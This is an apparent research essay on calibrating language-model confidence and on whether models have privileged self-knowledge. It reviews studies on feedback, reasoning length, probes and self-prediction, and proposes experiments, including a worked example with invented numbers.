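People who learn calibration from feedback show a similar pattern. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes an experiment in which participants completed 11 sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by detailed feedback. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result.

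Such quick learning would make sense if people mainly corrected their general level of confidence. Someone who is right 70% of the time will usually get between about 67% and 73% of 200 answers right, so 200 answers are enough to reveal a general habit of overconfidence. Learning finer distinctions would take many more answers.

The form of the feedback also matters. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal compared feedback of outcomes alone with several kinds of summary over four sessions of 55 forecasts. Feedback about the forecasters' calibration improved it. A calibration reward gives a model only a score for each answer, not a summary of this kind.

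Weather forecasters, the usual example of well-calibrated people, find out within a day or two whether it rained, and then they forecast again. The participants in these experiments had no such regular feedback outside the training sessions. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a forecaster who knows the outcomes of all earlier events can always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a forecaster facing a set of similar events can expect to be calibrated only if the forecaster considers the events independent.

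For example, suppose someone starts on an unfamiliar subject and thinks she is equally likely to know it well and get 90% of the questions right, or to know it poorly and get 50% right. Her confidence in any single answer should then be 70%. But after a thousand answers, the share she got right will be close to 90% or 50%, not 70%. If she learns the outcomes as she goes, she will know which it is after a few dozen answers and can adjust her confidence.

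When a language model answers questions in a new domain, its parameters are usually fixed and nobody tells it which answers were right. Even if each confidence figure were the best it could give, its confidence could still be 30 points too low on CommonsenseQA and 34 points too high on SimpleQA. More training on HotpotQA wouldn't necessarily reduce these errors, but a few hundred graded answers from the new domain would correct most of them.

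### What a domain has to supply

Graded outcomes are the most obvious requirement. Mathematics and trivia provide them immediately. Forecasting provides them later, but in large numbers and without anyone having to write an answer key. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and gives the reward once the events have happened. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, train the larger Qwen3-32B on such outcomes alone. The win rates in the football study also require similar situations to recur many times, which happens in football games but mostly not in elections.

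The questions must also differ in difficulty, since a model that gets 60% of every kind of question right gains nothing by telling them apart. On HotpotQA, the missing paragraphs supplied much of this variation. The range of difficulty matters too, because a model that rarely sees questions it gets right 95% of the time has little chance to learn when to write "95%". This may partly explain why the model trained on HotpotQA was so underconfident on CommonsenseQA.

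Finally, calibration requires a signal that the model can detect when it answers and that correlates with success. For calibration to transfer, the signal must also correlate with success in the new domain. A missing paragraph is a good warning sign on HotpotQA, but TriviaQA doesn't have that sign. An unfamiliar name could be a warning sign on both. On GPQA there may be little to detect, at least for a model of this size. Stated confidence, classifiers, probes and token probabilities all did poorly there, and the best AUROC among them was 0.60, with a margin of 0.06.

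## What evidence would separate self-knowledge from surface mimicry?

To separate self-knowledge from surface mimicry, researchers have to compare a model with an outsider that reads the same text, or change what the model knows without changing that text. Calibration scores can't separate the two, because they depend only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. The calibration reward has the same limit, so in the example of geography and chemistry questions, a model that based its confidence on the topic could earn as much as one that used an internal signal.

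The two models can get the same scores even if they are confident about different questions. Suppose each answers 1,000 questions, writing "80%" after 500 answers and "30%" after the other 500, and that 400 of the first group and 150 of the second are right. One model writes "80%" whenever a question mentions a famous person, and the other whenever its activations indicate that it has stored the answer. Both earn an average reward of 0.365, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.75, so no score based on these confidences and outcomes can distinguish them. When visible cues predict success about as well as an internal signal does, training may teach a model to use whichever is easier to learn.

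### Four ways to arrive at a confidence

Suppose someone asks a model when an obscure bridge opened. The model could arrive at its confidence in at least four ways:

- It could report an average, writing "60%" because it got 60% of its training questions right.
- It could judge how hard the question looks. Dates of little-known bridges are hard for most models, so it writes a low figure.
- It could read its own written reasoning, and lower its confidence if that reasoning is long or wavers between two dates.
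- It could use a knowledge-state signal, something in its activations that depends on whether it has stored the date, even when the question and the reasoning look the same.

A real model may well mix these signals. Only the knowledge-state signal would meet the standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which argues that a model with access to its own internal state should judge that state better than another model given the same text.

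Most of the reward-trained models had an AUROC above 0.5, so a pure average is easy to rule out. The other three policies are much harder to tell apart.

### How much the question alone predicts

A model can learn a lot about its errors from the questions. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to an English speaker who records how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. The English speaker can then predict mistakes by recognising the language, without understanding it.

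One experiment tested whether a model was judging only the question, and not its answer, by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones but keeping the original labels. The labels then had no connection to the answers beside them, so a model could learn only which questions tended to be answered incorrectly. This model did about as well as a probe, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Judging the question therefore explains only part of the success of the model trained on real answers.

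In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reduced questions to their names and nouns and used these to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The words accounted for much of the predictive accuracy on factual questions and on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They did not account for much of it on GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, where the problem's structure mattered more.

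Much of this difficulty is common to many models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models to predict which answers were right. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama's answers. On answers from Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.811 for a version trained only on Gemma's. Learning how other models fail therefore improved predictions about both.

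### Clues in the written reasoning

The length of a model's reasoning also predicts whether its answer is right. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale et al., 2025) tested four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on ten sets of questions. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning. On average, the AUROC for length was within two or three percentage points of the AUROC for the models' stated confidence.

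Length may work because it tracks hesitation. Devic and colleagues counted "forking tokens", such as "maybe" or "wait", where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread. In two reasoning models, the number of these tokens correlated closely with length (above 0.8 in the median dataset). For OpenThinker2-32B on TriviaQA, counting the word "maybe" gave an AUROC of 0.814, slightly above the 0.810 for length. They picked the best word for each dataset after seeing the results, which inflates the single-word scores. Still, anyone could make such a count without access to the model.

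This doesn't show that the models base their stated confidence on the length of their reasoning. Among answers with the same stated confidence, length still helped predict which were right. After the two signals were put on the same scale, their sum predicted correctness better than either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. The models were therefore not making full use of length, and their stated confidence contained information that length did not.

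Devic and colleagues found that length predicted errors within each difficulty level on 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. They controlled for difficulty because hard questions take longer to answer, so length might otherwise only reflect how hard a question is. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controls for difficulty more tightly by comparing solutions to the same problem. It sampled ten solutions to each of 150 problems from two small reasoning models and kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For the same problem, wrong solutions were over 5,500 tokens longer on average.

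The training algorithm could also produce the pattern. Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, which reduces the per-token penalty for long wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with and without this division. Length became a slightly better predictor of correctness in both cases, with its AUROC rising from 0.558 to 0.585 with the division and to 0.591 without it, so the division can't be the whole explanation. Training also made stated confidence a worse predictor, lowering its AUROC from 0.618 to 0.559 with the division and to 0.569 without it.

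Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training is needed for this effect. Devic and colleagues found that length became useful only after such training, but all their models were derived from Qwen2.5. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on MATH-500 and found almost no difference between those with reasoning training (average AUROC 0.872) and those without (0.878). It argues that length is informative wherever a task makes it vary enough.

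The relationship between length and accuracy also differs between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 solutions into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time at medium lengths but only 44% of the time in the longest group. Accuracy fell less with length for QwQ-32B, which usually writes very long solutions. A rule for judging accuracy by length that works for one model would therefore be unreliable for another.

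Confidence based on written reasoning partly reflects what a model knows. For example, a model that doesn't know when a bridge opened may try out several dates in its reasoning. But an outsider can get the same information by reading the text, and the reasoning can stop reflecting the model's knowledge if its writing style changes.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B separated LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 7B did itself. They conclude that what these models learn about uncertainty is probably not specific to one model. But Mistral could read the answers, and a model that knows more facts is better at judging whether any model's answers are correct.

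Xiao and colleagues tried to remove that advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions each of them would get right on MMLU, a broad exam. When the answers were visible, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did. When the answers were hidden, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's predictions about Llama 78.2%. These two figures are weak evidence, because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right and always predicting success would score about as well.

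Ashuach and colleagues also note that models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. If Gemma's activations show whether Gemma knows an answer, they will usually predict Llama's success as well, and Llama's own activations will seem to add nothing. The researchers therefore trained probes on all the questions but also tested them on only those where one model was right and the other wrong.

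The table shows the AUROC of a probe on a model's own activations minus that of the best probe on another model's, averaged over layers. The probes had only the question as input.

| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
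| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On factual questions where the models disagree, every model has a small but statistically significant advantage in predicting itself. The advantage starts at about layers 10 to 15, which would fit a signal that forms as the model retrieves a fact. There is no advantage in mathematics at any layer, perhaps because success depends more on the structure of the problem than on what a particular model has stored.

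The factual result is good evidence that some private information exists, but there isn't much of it. The published differences and percentages imply that even at the best layer, the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.61 on the TriviaQA disagreements. Testing on disagreements also exaggerates how much a model's own signal adds, because it handicaps the outside model. One model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any sign that the outside model knows the answer is a sign that the model being predicted got it wrong. The test also measures only what a probe can find, and a model's stated confidence may not draw on the same information.

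### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made the best-known case that language models have privileged access to themselves. They asked models about their behaviour in imagined situations, such as what the second character of their reply to a prompt would be. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same kind of examples of that model's behaviour, and then tested all the models on new tasks.

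Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater ability can't explain both results. Extra training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

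The advantage disappeared on other tasks. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, a trained Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models briefly simulate their own reply before reporting on it, which would work only for short replies.

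Predicting whether an answer is right differs from predicting what the answer will be, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. A model might simulate what it would write, but the simulation can't reveal whether the answer is true. They propose testing whether calibration carries over to very different questions, and whether a model predicts its own successes better than an outsider does. The first test seems weaker, because Xiao and colleagues found that an outsider's predictions also carry over to new datasets once their level is corrected using a small sample of graded answers.

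Later work on self-prediction is divided:

- *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models of Binder and colleagues needed special training first. It also controls for how similar two models' predictions are, since a model can seem to know itself merely because it resembles itself more than it resembles others.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. The outsider did as well in both directions.
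- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour. Their predictions from it had a correlation of 0.19 with what they went on to do, against 0.28 for predictions that Claude Sonnet 4 made from the same record.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage for self-access. A model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour better than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. This held even for Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning that could explain the advantage.

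The evidence for private information is clearest for short replies and recalled facts, where the outcome may depend on a single retrieval. This evidence fits a knowledge-state signal better for trivia than for long mathematical solutions. The division between the two is still a guess, because the explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* don't fit it neatly.

### Tests that could tell the policies apart

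The table gives the result that each policy predicts if a model uses only that policy.

| Test | Reports an average | Judges the question | Reads its own reasoning | Uses a knowledge-state signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside model predicts the errors from the same text | Outsider does as well | Outsider does as well | Outsider does as well | Outsider does worse |
| Researchers teach the model a fact, or make it forget one | Confidence stays the same | Confidence stays the same | Confidence changes if the reasoning does | Confidence changes |
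| Researchers compare questions that look equally hard | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC 0.5 | AUROC above 0.5 | AUROC above 0.5 |
| Researchers alter the internal signal and keep the text fixed | Confidence stays the same | Confidence stays the same | Confidence stays the same | Confidence changes |
| Researchers lengthen the reasoning without adding information | Confidence stays the same | Confidence stays the same | Confidence may fall | Confidence stays the same |
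| Researchers shuffle the outcomes during training | Same as normal training | Gain in AUROC disappears | Gain in AUROC disappears | Gain in AUROC disappears |

Each test can mislead. The outside model needs as many graded examples as the model it is predicting, and each model has to predict the other, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments. If both models tend to fail on the same questions, a tie is only weak evidence against self-knowledge.

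Comparing several attempts at one question holds constant both the question's difficulty and whether the model has stored the fact. A model with a perfect signal for "I know this" could therefore still fail to tell its better attempts from its worse ones. To test that signal, researchers need different questions that look equally hard, such as questions about the dates of equally obscure bridges.

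The steering and swap experiments by Kumaran and colleagues showed that stated confidence depends on an internal signal, and Guo and colleagues argue that reward training sharpens a structure of this kind. But a model that judges only how hard a question looks must also represent that judgement internally, and steering that representation would change its stated confidence. The prediction in the table holds only if researchers have found a signal that changes with the model's knowledge while the question stays the same.

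An easier test is to lengthen the reasoning while keeping the question and answer fixed. *U-Space* (2026) used this procedure on measures of uncertainty that researchers compute from a model's output. As the reasoning got longer, some measures rose and others fell because they combined the tokens differently. The same procedure would show whether a model's stated confidence also depends on length.

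Shuffling outcomes mainly tests whether a model learned anything beyond its average accuracy. Cacioli's control with shuffled confidence figures served this purpose. A refined test would shuffle outcomes only among questions that look equally hard. A model that bases its confidence on how hard the question looks would learn just as well as before, because each group keeps the same success rate. A model that uses its reasoning or a knowledge-state signal would lose its ability to tell right from wrong answers within a group. In a reward experiment, researchers should shuffle only the outcomes used to score confidence and leave the answers fixed, or the model will also learn to answer badly.

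### A worked example

Teaching a model new facts is probably the most direct test, because it changes what the model knows while the question stays the same.

Researchers choose 200 obscure bridges whose opening dates a model mostly gets wrong, and randomly divide them into two groups of 100. They train the model on sentences that include the opening dates of the bridges in one group, and on similar sentences about the location and materials of those in the other, so that all 200 names are equally familiar. None of the sentences mention confidence.

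They then ask the model for the dates again, with a confidence for each. In a second round, they give the model hesitant reasoning in the same style and the correct date for each bridge, and ask only for its confidence in that date.

| Bridges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Confidence with supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date taught | 20% | 80% | 30% | 66% | 48% |
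| Other facts taught | 20% | 20% | 30% | 36% | 36% |

Confidence rose by 36 percentage points for the bridges with taught dates and by 6 for the others. The smaller rise shows how much mere familiarity with the name can do. The difference is the effect of knowing the date:

(66 − 30) − (36 − 30) = 30 points

Accuracy rose by 60 points more in the group with taught dates, and the extra rise in confidence was about half as large. A model that reported an average or based its confidence only on the question would show no difference in confidence between the groups.

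The 30 points could still come from the model's reasoning, which probably became shorter and less hesitant once the model had learned the date. The supplied text removes that clue. The remaining difference is 48 − 36 = 12 points, which must come from something the model has stored. If confidence varies by about 25 points from bridge to bridge, the standard error of this difference is 25 × √(2/100) = 3.5 points, so a 12-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. This imaginary model's confidence depends on its own reasoning but also on a knowledge-state signal.

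In a related experiment on behaviour, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it replied to other prompts. Without any new training in self-prediction, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had partly shifted with its behaviour, as they should if they draw on its current state. A similar test of calibration would have to change what the model knows and then check whether its confidence changes to match.

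Making a model forget a fact would reverse the test, but the result could be harder to interpret. If the method only stops the model from saying the date, the model might still store it, and the model's confidence might then rightly stay high.

### Missing paragraphs are a visible clue

Damani and colleagues trained their main model on HotpotQA. This dataset is a poor test of self-knowledge if some of the relevant paragraphs are missing, because any reader can see that information is missing.

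Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is right 60% of the time when given both relevant paragraphs, 35% with one and 10% with none, and that there are 100 questions of each kind. If the model only checked how many relevant paragraphs it had and wrote "60%", "35%" or "10%" accordingly, it would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.74 overall but 0.5 within each group. Reporting results separately for the three groups would expose this policy.

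Another option is to remove all the paragraphs. Ashuach and colleagues gave models only the HotpotQA questions, so the models had to rely on memory. The small advantage they found for self-prediction therefore can't come from differences in which paragraphs were missing. Damani and colleagues' model still showed some discrimination on HotpotQA questions with all their paragraphs, but question difficulty or signs of trouble in the model's reasoning could explain this.

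### Does it matter which policy a model uses?

One could object that the distinction doesn't matter in practice. A doctor needs answers marked "70%" to be right 70% of the time, whether the figure came from the model's memory or from the wording of the question. If an outside model gives better estimates, as in some of the experiments by Kapoor and Xiao, she should use those.

The objection is sound as long as the questions and the model stay the same, but policies that earn equal rewards in training can give very different results when the cues change. One such cue is reasoning length, whose AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 on unfamiliar kinds of questions in all eight models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Developers also train models to reason more briefly to save computation, as in *ShorterBetter*. Suppose a model has learned to write "80%"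 after short reasoning and "40%" after long reasoning. If further training makes nearly all its reasoning short, it will write "80%" after nearly every answer, including the ones it gets wrong.

A model that bases its confidence on how hard a question looks fails in a different way. It may learn a fact from an update or lose one in later training, but the question looks as hard as before, so its confidence doesn't reflect the change. In the transfer results of Damani and colleagues, confidence was much too low on easy questions and much too high on obscure ones. These results show how large such errors can become, although they don't reveal which policy caused them.

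A knowledge-state signal isn't guaranteed to work everywhere either. Ashuach and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal states looked the same when it retrieved a false belief as when it retrieved a true one. A model with such a signal would be confident in the misconceptions it has learned. In mathematics, where they found no private information, asking for self-knowledge may be pointless, and a well-trained outsider could do just as well. The case for self-knowledge is better for factual questions, where two models can read the same words but only one has learned the answer.
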